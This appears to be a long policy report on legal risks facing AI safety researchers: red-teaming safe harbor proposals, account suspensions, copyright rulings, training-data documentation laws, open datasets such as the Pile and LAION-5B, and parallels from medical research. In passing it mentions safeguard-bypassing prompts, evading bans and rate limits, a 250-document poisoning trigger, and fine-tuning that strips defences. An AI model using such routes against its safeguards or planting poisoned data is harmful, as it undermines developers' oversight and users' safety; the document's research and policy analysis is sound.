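Since 2024, AI researchers have campaigned for protection from the companies whose models they test. A company can close a researcher's account or sue if a test breaks its terms of service. The campaigners want companies to promise not to do either to people acting in good faith. Such promises would not exempt anyone from a documentation law, but the campaign has produced more direct evidence that AI researchers fear legal consequences than the debates over AB 2013 and the EU AI Act have.

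The main proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), asks companies for a legal safe harbor against lawsuits and a technical safe harbor against account suspensions.

### What researchers have reported

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven AI companies. Six of them (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney) prohibited common safety tests, such as trying to bypass a model's safeguards. Companies write these rules to deter malicious users, but the rules also apply to researchers testing whether the safeguards work. The team found an appeals process for suspended accounts at only three of the companies.

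The team knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, but one case is public. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the 23 authors, had investigated whether the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted pictures. The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Unrefunded fees in such cases soon reach hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult because the company also blocks credit cards and email addresses. Midjourney warned in its terms that if anyone's copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

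An account suspension can harm more than one project, because researchers often need the same account for other work. Longpre et al. report, based on informal discussions with colleagues, that some researchers wait until someone else has safely tried a type of test, while others share their results only with close contacts or choose milder subjects than they otherwise would.

The suspensions are good evidence that companies interrupt legitimate research, but the evidence that fear prevents research is weaker. Longpre and colleagues did not count the researchers who changed their plans, and they acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who gave up on safety research, which could make the problem look smaller than it is. But the people describing the problem were also campaigning for a remedy. None of their AI examples is a named project that somebody abandoned, and Southen published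 the Midjourney findings.

They also cite a 2023 Ars Technica report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying the social network X for fear that Elon Musk might sue them. This comes closer to counting lost work, though it concerns social media research rather than AI research.

In an open letter accompanying the proposal, signatories asked for the two proposed safe harbors and for independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications, so that companies would not choose their own evaluators, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). The early signatories included academics, journalists, artists and lawyers, as ETCentric reported in *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*, and the total eventually passed 350. The signatures are evidence of broad support for the idea, but they do not show that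 companies had interfered with the signatories' work.

That June, three of the authors took the argument to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), which accused companies of "implicitly threatening to ban" researchers who demonstrate safety flaws. An implied threat may well deter people, but it is harder to document than a suspension.

### The two promises and their conditions

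Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets rules for testing its systems and reporting flaws. The company would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US anti-hacking law. It would also give up claims under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works, and would waive its own terms of use as far as the research required.

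Longpre and colleagues want researchers to be able to justify their conduct in court, so that the company does not have the final say on whether they acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved "final and sole discretion" over this in their existing protections for security research. Such protections are of little use to a researcher whose findings have embarrassed the company.

A company's promise cannot prevent a criminal prosecution. In some places it is a crime to generate certain content, particularly images, even for a test. Longpre and colleagues suggest that governments deal with this through legislation or a policy statement. The US Department of Justice issued such a statement in 2022, saying that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the CFAA.

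Under the technical safe harbor, a company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise the accounts of researchers who follow its rules, and would reinstate any it had suspended by mistake. In one of the two arrangements Longpre and colleagues propose, universities or non-profits would approve researchers in advance, give them access through the institution's own account keys and take responsibility for any misuse.

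Under one safe harbor proposal, researchers register their plans with the AI company before they start. If the company's systems later flag an account, staff check whether the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, whether the violations match the registered plan, and whether the researcher has followed the disclosure rules. A researcher who still loses access can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer.

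In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company had listed, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also have to avoid disrupting the service or looking at other people's data. Anyone who came across such data by accident would have to stop, report it and delete every copy.

The check on institutions would cause problems for some researchers. Nadaf, who studied emergent misalignment with Turner's adapters, lists no institution, and cds-jb is an individual Hugging Face user. Longpre and colleagues want the list of recognised institutions to include non-profits such as EleutherAI, which might vouch for outsiders, but an unaffiliated researcher would still need to find a sponsor.

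### Company objections

Companies have reason to worry about misuse, since someone who asks a model for help with a weapon could claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor depends on how people behave, which the company can check afterwards. Someone who broke the law or never reported a flaw would get no protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a summary of the proposal by several of the same authors for the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that the present rules mostly deter people who respect rules, while malicious users continue to exploit the same flaws.

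This reply is convincing for bias, inaccuracy and most other flaws. It is less convincing for dangerous technical information, because a later review cannot undo the release of an answer the model has already given. Advance approval would be slower but safer for that kind of testing.

Telling researchers apart from attackers also takes staff time. Longpre and colleagues would have universities and non-profits do much of this work, as the University of Michigan already does as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. They concede that a company might approve only a few partners and leave out more critical organisations. A company that did not want to share decisions about access could instead offer an open appeals process.

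Wider access may also expose a company's trade secrets. Disclosure policies usually restrict what researchers can publish, but Longpre and colleagues accept that those restrictions become harder to enforce as the number of researchers grows. They also say their proposal needs more engagement with counterarguments and more empirical study of the trade-offs.

The disagreement over publication looks easier to settle. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic tells researchers in its disclosure policy not to reveal a vulnerability without notice, but says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. The usual 90-day delay would give a company time to fix most flaws without letting it suppress the findings.

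### The copyright petition

Campaigners also asked the government for protection. Section 1201 of the DMCA lets the Librarian of Congress grant temporary exemptions every three years, on the advice of the US Copyright Office. In June 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. Cohen reports in *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner’s Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming* that the Department of Justice later wrote in support of protecting AI research, as did Senator Mark Warner, who called research into bias and other harmful outputs "essential to ensuring public safety and equity".

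The government refused the proposed exemption for AI security research in October 2024. By then the request covered "trustworthiness" research on AI systems in general, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

The Copyright Office's reasoning was more favorable to researchers than the refusal itself. As the Center for Cybersecurity Policy explains, the Office concluded that section 1201 does not apply to several common practices, including using prompts to get past a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban and evading rate limits. A researcher in Southen's position would therefore not break section 1201 just by opening another account, though doing so might still break the company's terms.

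Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, told Security Magazine that the law had often deterred researchers, but that they could now use the named techniques without fearing it. But a clarification protects less than an exemption would. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that section 1201 probably still bans researchers from breaking encryption to study AI flaws unrelated to security.

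The Copyright Office's decision also did not change the CFAA. HackerOne (2025), whose platform lets organisations invite outsiders to look for security flaws, complained that the Department of Justice's charging policy still did not explicitly cover AI testing for harms unrelated to security. A researcher who tests a chatbot for racial bias therefore has less assurance of not being prosecuted than one who tests whether its users' passwords can be stolen.

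The next copyright rulemaking is under way. Petitions closed on 24 August 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office has grouped the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December to submit their first evidence. The Office's overview, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, names only one class, which concerns repair, so it is unclear whether anyone has asked again for an AI research exemption.

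The U.S. Copyright Office intends to recommend renewing all but one of the current exemptions to the ban on breaking digital locks. *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists good-faith security research but nothing specific to AI safety. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027, and a new one would probably start then too. The outcome matters little to most people who build model organisms, because they can download open weights without breaking a digital lock.

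### What companies have adopted

OpenAI made the clearest change, extending its safe harbor from security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal. Longpre's team welcomed this but found the scope ambiguous. Cohere already allowed deliberate stress testing if researchers reported the harmful results immediately, though it made no explicit legal promise. The other companies that offered legal protection limited it to security research.

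Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. This policy brief shares six authors with the original proposal and reuses the 2024 paper's comparison of companies, so it is not new evidence that companies had ignored the proposal. The brief does fairly criticize several companies for unevenly keeping the pledge they made at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

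In 2025, Longpre and several of the same colleagues published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems. They proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a shared system for alerting every company that a flaw might affect. They again asked for legal safe harbors, since few people will report a flaw if the report could be used against them.

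In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, which its customers can adopt instead of writing their own. A company that adopts it promises not to sue or report good-faith researchers, and exempts them from terms that would interfere with their research. The statement covers any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is much broader than traditional security. However, it includes no independent appeal and no explicit promise to restore a suspended account, so it provides most of the legal safe harbor but little of the technical one.

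HackerOne named no adopters when it announced its AI safe harbor framework. It listed Anthropic among the organisations that use its services, but customers have to adopt the safe harbor separately. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's requests for comment. CyberScoop also reported that OpenAI selects its own network of outside testers, some of whom may work only five to ten hours a year. Such a network can find serious flaws, but the company chooses the testers and decides what they examine.

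No major AI company is publicly known to have adopted both safe harbors in full, though companies may have improved their policies without announcing it. The 2024 comparison covers products as old as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a new review of the same seven companies would be useful.

### Why these promises do not reach documentation duties

A company can waive its own right to sue a researcher or close an account, but it cannot waive anyone else's rights. HackerOne's text states that a company adopting it cannot authorise research on other companies' systems and that "third parties are not bound". Prosecutors and regulators are also third parties, so if AB 2013 requires a student to describe some training data, neither OpenAI nor Meta can excuse the student.

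The campaign's open letter is about proprietary models, especially those with millions of users, whereas researchers build most model organisms on open-weight ones. Longpre and colleagues note that Meta's Llama models are popular with researchers partly because anyone who has downloaded the weights can test them without risk of losing an account.

Researchers cannot always switch to open-weight models, and anyone who needs to study a particular closed model depends on its owner for access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), DeepSeek and Meta had published the weights of their frontier models, but Google and xAI had released only those of less advanced models. Anthropic had recently given employee-level access to one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

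Open-weight models can also have restrictive terms. Llama 2's licence ended a user's right to use the model if they used its outputs in intellectual property litigation. Enforcing such a term is harder than closing an account, because the company cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer.

The two legal risks therefore fall mainly on different researchers. Someone who prompts a closed chatbot may break the company's terms, but has not released a model and has no training data to describe. Fine-tuning Qwen on a laboratory machine puts no account at risk, but the researcher may have to write a disclosure before uploading the result.

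Some projects face both risks. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface, where the company could have stopped them, and also published an open-weight model. A student who asks a commercial model to write thousands of harmful medical answers may break the provider's terms, then need to document those answers when uploading a model trained on them. HackerOne's safe harbor probably would not help this student, because it protects people who test a company's system for flaws, and the student is using the system to make a dataset.

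The documentation duty could increase the risk a student faces from a company whose commercial model they used to make research data. A student who truthfully named the model in an AB 2013 disclosure would be publishing evidence of a possible breach of the company's terms. A general description such as "a commercial language model" would reduce the risk, and so would a company safe harbor that covered making research data.

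Confidentiality can also conflict with documentation requirements. Suppose a team finds a flaw in a closed chatbot, promises to keep it secret for 90 days and trains an open model on the transcripts. AB 2013 would require the team to describe that data when it released the model. The team could keep the description general or release the model after the 90 days. Waiting would rarely be much of a burden, since papers usually take longer than that to appear.

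Governments could adopt one part of the safe harbor idea, a promise not to enforce, without changing the law. California's attorney general could announce that the office will not bring AB 2013 cases against people who release models only for study, much as the Department of Justice did for security research. The EU's AI Office could make a similar statement. Such announcements would be quicker than passing a research exemption and might reassure a university's lawyers. They would also be less secure. In California, a later attorney general could withdraw the announcement, and the state's other public prosecutors would not have to follow it.

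### Comparing the two legal risks

| | Company terms | Documentation laws |
|---|---|---|
| What creates the risk | Testing a closed model in a way its owner forbids | Releasing a new or modified model without the required documents |
| Who can act | The company | Mainly regulators and public prosecutors |
| What the researcher may lose | The account and any work that depends on it | Time spent on paperwork, or a penalty for not doing it |
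| Who can remove the risk | The company | Legislators, and enforcers in part |
| Known cases among AI researchers | Suspensions at four companies | None publicly reported |

No researcher seems to have publicly reported that AB 2013 or the EU AI Act stopped a project or prevented an upload. The evidence that company terms harm AI researchers is clearly stronger.

The difference may partly reflect what people notice. A suspended researcher knows the date, the company and usually the experiment that led to the suspension, whereas a lawyer's advice not to upload a model leaves no such record. Nobody appears to have surveyed researchers about such advice. The laws are also new, so cases have had little time to emerge.

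Some of the researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to responded to unclear rules by sharing results only with people they knew. Under a documentation law, a team might similarly send its model to colleagues on request but not post it publicly. Counting papers would miss this effect because the work would still appear in a journal, but strangers would find it much harder to repeat the experiment. This suggests that a survey should ask how teams share their models.

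There is also reason to expect documentation laws to stop fewer projects than company bans on testing, even after researchers have become familiar with the laws. When a company forbids a test, a researcher needs its consent to run the test with permission. A documentation law lets the researcher go ahead after describing the data. It blocks the project in a similar way only when the researcher cannot supply that description, as would happen if California's law turned out to cover the base model's training data.

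## Open training datasets, replication and legal exposure

Under a documentation law, researchers must describe their training data, and a page or two is often enough. Replicating their experiments usually requires the data itself. But publishing data carries legal risks that a description mostly avoids, as the makers of the Pile and LAION-5B, two widely used open datasets, found in 2023.

### What a replication needs

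Some safety experiments depend on controlling every document in a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model is harder to make dangerous if its training data leaves out dangerous biology. Safeguards that developers add to an open-weight model after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The team therefore trained several models from scratch, with the same architecture but different data.

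The filter had two stages. The team used Llama 3.3 70B to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology, then searched all the training data for those terms. More than 91% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of them and passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier trained partly on expert-labelled examples checked the rest. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the term list had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The team repeated some of the remaining data when training the filtered models, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

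The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training defences. One of those defences, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful subjects. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly broke this defence, but it had no effect on the filtered models. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on unrelated subjects.

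The finding is limited because the team used multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and its models are weaker than other open models of their size. Filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone pasted into the prompt, and no combination of defences survived an attack that combined such prompts with fine-tuning. Filtering seems to work on precise knowledge but not on tendencies such as toxic language. Even so, Bengio and colleagues call training data filtering and curation the safeguard currently hardest to remove after release.

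A summary of data sources would not have made this experiment possible, and it would not let anyone repeat it.

| What a repeat needs | What a legal summary offers | What O'Brien and colleagues released |
|---|---|---|
| The training documents | Their sources and approximate quantity | Both training mixes |
| The rules for removing documents | At most, a general account of cleaning | The filtering code |
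| The removed documents | Nothing | Withheld as a precaution |
| The training settings | Nothing | Published |
| A matching model trained on unfiltered data | Nothing | Published |

Someone with the released data and code could probably reconstruct most of the withheld documents by rerunning the filter. A well-funded academic group could manage the computing. Training one of these models would take about a week on 80 H100 chips, under the European Commission's assumptions about chip speed.

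The EU's template for training data summaries asks most developers that crawl the web to list the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content they took from each. The list can help show whether a model learned from a particular newspaper, but not which pages the developer kept from each domain. The template also asks how developers removed illegal content. Virology papers are legal, so a company could filter out thousands of them without having to mention it. Companies' own accounts would not provide this information either, since O'Brien and colleagues found none that described such filtering precisely.

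Some problems are also too small to appear in a summary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data made a model misbehave when it received a particular prompt. A modern training set contains hundreds of millions of documents. A developer could truthfully describe all its sources without knowing about those 250, and an outsider would have to search the dataset to find them.

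### The Pile and its pirated books

In December 2020, EleutherAI released the Pile, a dataset of more than 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources. Small research groups could use it to train language models at a time when OpenAI kept its training data private. One source, Books3, held about 197,000 books copied from Bibliotik, a file-sharing site for pirated books. EleutherAI named Bibliotik in the paper that accompanied the dataset.

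In the summer of 2023, the Danish Rights Alliance, an anti-piracy group, got the site that hosted Books3 to remove it. In August, the journalist Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that he had identified more than 170,000 of the titles in Books3, and the magazine later let authors search for their own books. The original download of the Pile also disappeared, though copies continued to circulate and volunteers posted versions without the books.

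Meta named Books3 in its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model, and authors including the comedian Sarah Silverman cited that paper when they sued the company in July. In its Llama 2 paper, released eleven days later, Meta said only that the data came from publicly available sources. It had probably written most of that paper before the suit, so the suit alone can't explain why Meta disclosed less. In October another group of authors sued EleutherAI alongside Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg, but later dropped EleutherAI from the case.

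The American rulings since then are mixed for researchers. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412* (2026), an analysis of a bill on copyrighted training data, Judge Vince Chhabria found that Meta's training was fair use on the evidence in that case. He suggested that authors with better evidence of market harm would often win, but that training for non-profit purposes such as medical research might still be fair use. In a case against Anthropic, another California court also accepted the training itself but held that pirating books that are otherwise available is infringement, even if the developer uses the copies only for training and immediately deletes them. Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion.

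A non-profit safety team may therefore have a good defence for training a model on books, but a much weaker one for downloading Books3 to do it. This matters for replication because EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on the Pile, which includes Books3. It released many intermediate versions of each model and recorded the order of the training data, so researchers can study when a model learns or memorises something. The models are still available, but a newcomer who wants to retrain them exactly needs the original dataset, including the pirated books. No one seems to have counted the projects that stopped for this reason.

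EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, a replacement for the Pile, in June 2025. It has about eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text from 30 sources. The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, which performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of that size. The dataset gives safety researchers a legally safer starting point for new experiments, but it does not help them check old results that depended on the Pile.

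EleutherAI wrote in its announcement of the Common Pile that copyright lawsuits had barely changed how companies obtain data but had made them much less open about it. It added that researchers at some companies said lawsuits had kept them from publishing work on training data. This account is second-hand and comes from a former defendant, but it describes research that people did and could not release.

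### LAION-5B and the illegal images

In 2022, the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a set of 5.85 billion links to web images, with their captions. Developers used the dataset to train open image models, including early versions of Stable Diffusion.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published the study of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B that California's legislators later cited. Thiel compared the dataset's entries with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, then used classifiers to look for similar images. Outside checks confirmed 1,008 of the suspected entries. LAION withdrew the dataset and a smaller one as the findings became public.

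The replacement, Re-LAION-5B, appeared at the end of August 2024. LAION had worked with Thiel and child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada, and removed 2,236 links that matched their lists. People with old copies could compare them with the new version and delete the same entries.

For eight months, there was no official copy of the dataset. Researchers who wanted to retrain an image model on the same data had to wait or use an old copy, and downloading the images it linked to risked collecting abuse material, which is a crime in most countries whatever the purpose. The withdrawal also affected people looking for other problems in the data, such as Abeba Birhane and colleagues, who had already found hateful content in LAION's datasets. Even now, nobody can rebuild the original collection exactly, because many of the links no longer work.

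In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed a copyright claim against LAION by Robert Kneschke, a German photographer. LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from a stock photo site to check that the picture matched its caption, although the site's terms forbade automated downloading. The court relied on section 60d of Germany's copyright act, which lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining. It held that building a dataset can count as scientific research if the aim is to gain knowledge from it later, and it gave weight to LAION's publishing the dataset free of charge. Companies also used the dataset, but LAION still qualified for the exception because Kneschke had not shown that any company controlled LAION or had privileged access to its results.

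The Hamburg appeals court upheld the result in December 2025. It accepted the research exception and applied section 44b, a general data-mining exception that companies can also use. Rights holders can opt out of section 44b, but the court was not persuaded that software could have read the site's plain-language terms as an opt-out in 2021, when LAION made the copy. The court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

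These rulings protect the copying that went into making the dataset. They do not settle whether someone else may train a model on it, and they would not protect a German group that redistributed whole books, as EleutherAI did, because LAION had published only links and captions. But the courts treated openness as evidence of a research purpose, whereas in the United States it mostly made it easier for plaintiffs to identify whom to sue.

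### Harm that disclosure caused and harm it revealed

Most of the harm behind these losses happened before the datasets were made public, so openness did not cause it. Somebody had copied the books without permission before EleutherAI documented where they came from. The children had already been abused, and the images were already online, before LAION linked to them. Openness allowed Thiel to find the links and LAION to remove them. If a company had collected the same images for a private dataset, no outsider could have found them there.

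Publishing the datasets did add some harm of its own. A public list of links can lead people to abuse images, and a convenient download of 197,000 pirated books makes piracy easier. Both harms come from distributing the data. A summary such as "images linked from public websites" or "books from Bibliotik" would have caused neither, though authors could still have used the second to identify whom to sue.

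The remaining problem is unequal treatment. A company that trained on pirated books without disclosing it faced less legal risk, at least for a while, than one that named its source. This gives companies a reason to disclose less, and there is some evidence that they have done so as a result.

### Whether companies now disclose less

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of information they might publish. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Companies earned 15% of the available points for describing the properties of their data, such as its size and languages, and 31% for explaining how they acquired it. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored nothing on data properties. Only IBM earned every point in both categories.

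The fall in the average score overstates the change in disclosure. The team replaced 55 of the 100 questions, made several others stricter, and left only nine unchanged. It also assessed a different set of companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time. Mistral lost 37 points, but it submitted no report in 2025, so the researchers had to rely on public information. Meta and OpenAI did submit reports and still lost 29 and 14 points. Overall disclosure has probably declined, but the index can't show by how much, and the new questions make it even harder to isolate a trend in disclosure about data.

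Wan and colleagues give copyright litigation as one reason companies are secretive about training data, but they do not think it explains everything, because companies under similar legal pressure behave very differently. Business customers may want to know what is in a model before they build on it, and the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's own choices matter a great deal.

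Developers that publish a model's weights may still disclose little about its data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose models safety researchers often fine-tune, each earned only one of the five points for data properties, for disclosing the data's size. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, though it praises the Swiss consortium behind Apertus for its openness.

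The index leaves out universities and non-profits, so it can't be used to tell whether EleutherAI or Ai2 has become more cautious. Wan and colleagues also finished collecting their scores before the Commission could enforce the EU's summary duty. They expect that duty to improve disclosure, and the next edition should show whether it has. Auditors would benefit if companies scored higher for naming their data sources. Repeating Deep Ignorance with a company's data would depend instead on whether outsiders can obtain or reconstruct the data, which the index scores separately.

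### California's AB 412

AB 412 would have gone beyond a summary by helping copyright owners find out whether a developer had used their particular works. Early versions required developers to document the copyrighted works in their training data. The final version, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026), would only have required them to answer owners' requests. A developer would have had 30 days to search its datasets for exact or substantially similar copies of registered works and send the owner a list of matches. An owner who got no answer would have had to give the developer another 30 days to comply, and could then have sued for at least $1,000 per violation, with each day of delay counting as a separate violation.

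The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the bill in a letter on 1 June, arguing that large companies can afford at least to attempt such searches, so the burden would entrench the biggest firms at the expense of everyone else (EFF, 2026). It welcomed a new exemption for universities and governments but objected that independent developers and open-source projects had none. A coalition of opponents made a similar argument about smaller companies. Many of its members were business and technology trade associations with their own reasons to dislike the bill, but Creative Commons and Public Knowledge, two non-profits that promote access to knowledge, also opposed it.

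The bill's sponsors were an artists' association and two performers' groups, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Their main reply was that copyright owners have no affordable alternative. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained that AB 2013's high-level summaries do not show whether a model was trained on a particular drawing, so an illustrator who wants to know has to file an expensive lawsuit. The Concept Art Association added that developers would benefit too, because they could reassure owners whose work they had not used and negotiate licences with the others. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told a hearing that the bill "does not say whether or how models can be trained", according to CalMatters.

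After EFF's letter, legislators amended the bill in ways that partly addressed the objection about small developers. They dropped the standing duty to document copyrighted works and limited the bill to models in commercial use or with "reasonably foreseeable" commercial use. They also kept an exemption for models trained entirely on datasets that anyone can download for free. This exemption would probably have covered the Deep Ignorance models, since the team published its training mixes.

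Most model organisms, which are research models made deliberately flawed, would have been in a worse position. Someone who fine-tunes Llama or Qwen cannot publish the base model's data, so the public-data exemption would not apply. The university exemption covered only models "developed and used solely by" universities or government bodies, so a university team would probably have lost it by posting a model for anyone to download. A licence that allows commercial use would also make commercial use easy to foresee. The work might have been light, because developers had to search only the records they held, and a student with 7,000 synthetic examples could do that in minutes. But the student would also have needed to set up a web page for requests and keep every request for at least five years.

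The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*, and two Senate committees approved it in June 2026. It stalled on 13 August, when a committee held it, according to CalMatters' *AB 412* (2026). The two-year legislative session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

### Which developers a mandate exposes

EleutherAI and LAION published their data voluntarily, years before the EU or California required anyone to describe such data, so documentation mandates did not cause the legal trouble described here. The claims against them rested on copyright law, and abuse images would have been illegal whether or not anyone had documented them.

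A mandatory summary adds very little legal exposure for developers as open as these, because a potential plaintiff can already search the dataset. It reveals much more about a company that has disclosed nothing. Overall, mandates should narrow the gap in exposure between open and closed developers if regulators insist on specific answers. If regulators accept "publicly available data" as a description, closed companies will keep most of their advantage, and the developers who answer fully will again be the easiest to sue.

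Small teams that train on ordinary web text and release the weights but not the data have the most to fear. Copyright owners would learn something new from a truthful summary of the training data, and these teams have no legal department to handle the response. Plaintiffs may not find them attractive targets, since a research group can rarely pay large damages. The authors who sued EleutherAI soon dropped it from the case while pursuing its wealthier co-defendants. A university's lawyers may still prefer not to rely on plaintiffs making the same choice.

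Such a team can reduce its risk by training on the Common Pile or another openly licensed collection. Many experiments would lose little from this, but it would not work for every question. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, needed web text containing dangerous biology so they could test the effect of removing it.

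## Measured effects of compliance rules on medical and biosecurity research

Documentation rules for AI are too new for anyone to have measured their long-run effect on research. Comparable rules in medicine and biosecurity are about two decades old, and researchers have counted studies, patients and papers before and after those rules took effect. Most of the rules required far more than a description of training data. They are useful mainly because their effects varied so much, which gives some idea of what makes a rule burdensome.

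### Patient records in the United States

Since April 2003 the HIPAA Privacy Rule has restricted how American hospitals and insurers share health records. A researcher who wants identifiable records usually needs each patient's signed authorisation or a waiver. Waivers come from an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that approves an institution's research on people, or from a separate privacy board.

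Ness (2007), in *Influence of the HIPAA Privacy Rule on Health Research*, surveyed epidemiologists through 13 professional societies and received 1,527 usable responses. On a scale from 1 to 5, 67.8% rated the difficulty the rule added to research at 4 or 5, while only a quarter thought it had improved patients' privacy. The survey also provides a rare direct measure of a chilling effect. According to the medical news site MDedge, one in nine respondents had thought of a study but never submitted it because they expected their IRB to refuse it under the rule.

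The societies emailed 10,347 addresses, but many epidemiologists belong to more than one society, so nobody can calculate a response rate. People frustrated by the rule were probably more likely to answer. The National Academies' *Effect of the HIPAA Privacy Rule on Health Research*, a 2009 review of the evidence, also covers a survey of 396 lead researchers by AcademyHealth, a society for health services researchers, in which 10% had held back a study for the same reason. The similar results are mildly reassuring, but both surveys relied on volunteers and may share the same bias.

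Recruitment records are better evidence than opinions. Before the rule, Ness's Pittsburgh study of pre-eclampsia (dangerous high blood pressure in pregnancy) recruited 12.4 women a week. In 2002 the hospital stopped recruitment for four months while it worked out how to comply. Once the rule took effect, the hospital refused all waivers, and the study recruited 2.5 women a week. The hospital began granting waivers in October 2003, and recruitment rose to 5.7. After a merger in June 2004 it withdrew them, and recruitment fell to 3.3. The rule stayed the same throughout these last three periods, so the hospital's changing interpretation of it probably caused the swings. These figures come from only one project, and the last covers a single month.

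A study at the University of Wisconsin tracked proposals for research on medical records. When the university began complying with the rule, the share that needed review by the full IRB rose from 7% to 16%. Researchers abandoned 77% of the proposals in that larger group, or about one in eight of all proposals. The study covered only three months after the change, and nobody asked the researchers why they had given up. The National Academies found no evidence that the full reviews were needed to protect patients.

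Hospitals also refused research that the rule allowed. In Los Angeles County, 6 of 27 hospitals declined to join a low-risk observational study of children injured in car crashes, although all 27 had earlier approved an experimental trial of emergency airway treatment. Researchers in Washington state asked 19 hospitals to accept their university's approval, as the rule permits, and none did. Nine required a full review, mainly because they feared the penalties.

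Complying with the rule often added only modest work. In a survey by the HMO Research Network, a group of research centres within health care organisations, investigators reported a median of 20 additional staff hours, although 12% reported 100 or more. Yet 65% said the rule made them hesitate to pursue new study ideas. Only 89 people responded, but the results suggest that compliance hours are a poor measure of how much a rule discourages researchers.

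The study with the strongest design was a randomised experiment at the Mayo Clinic with 6,939 patients. About 55% took part when they did not have to sign an authorisation form, and under 40% when they did. The form was only one page long, and the researchers found no sign that the lower response had skewed their sample. Elsewhere, authorisation added about two pages to consent forms, usually in college-level English.

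### Clinical trials in Europe

The EU adopted its Clinical Trials Directive in 2001 and required member states to apply it by May 2004. *The Clinical Trials Directive* (Hartmann and Hartmann-Vareilles, 2006) explains that researchers had to get ethical approval and a national regulator's authorisation before enrolling anyone. They also had to follow strict manufacturing and conduct standards and report any later changes to the trial. The directive made no substantial distinction between commercial and academic trials, according to *Time Spent for Activation of Non-Profit Studies in Oncology in Italy*. A university comparing two familiar treatments therefore faced much the same process as a company testing a new drug.

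*Impact assessment of the European Clinical Trials Directive* (Hartmann, 2012) compared annual trial applications in six countries in the three years before and the three years after each country changed its law.

| Country | Non-commercial trials a year | Change | Change in commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 592 to 256 | −57% | −12% |
| France | 310 to 247 | −20% | −18% |
| Spain | 130 to 104 | −20% | +25% |
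| Netherlands | 292 to 246 | −16% | −13% |
| Germany | 197 to 259 | +31% | −10% |
| Italy | 153 to 260 | +70% | +11% |

Academic research did much worse than commercial research in Britain and Spain, but only slightly worse in France and the Netherlands. Germany's increase may be partly an artefact, because some academic studies did not have to notify the regulator before the change.

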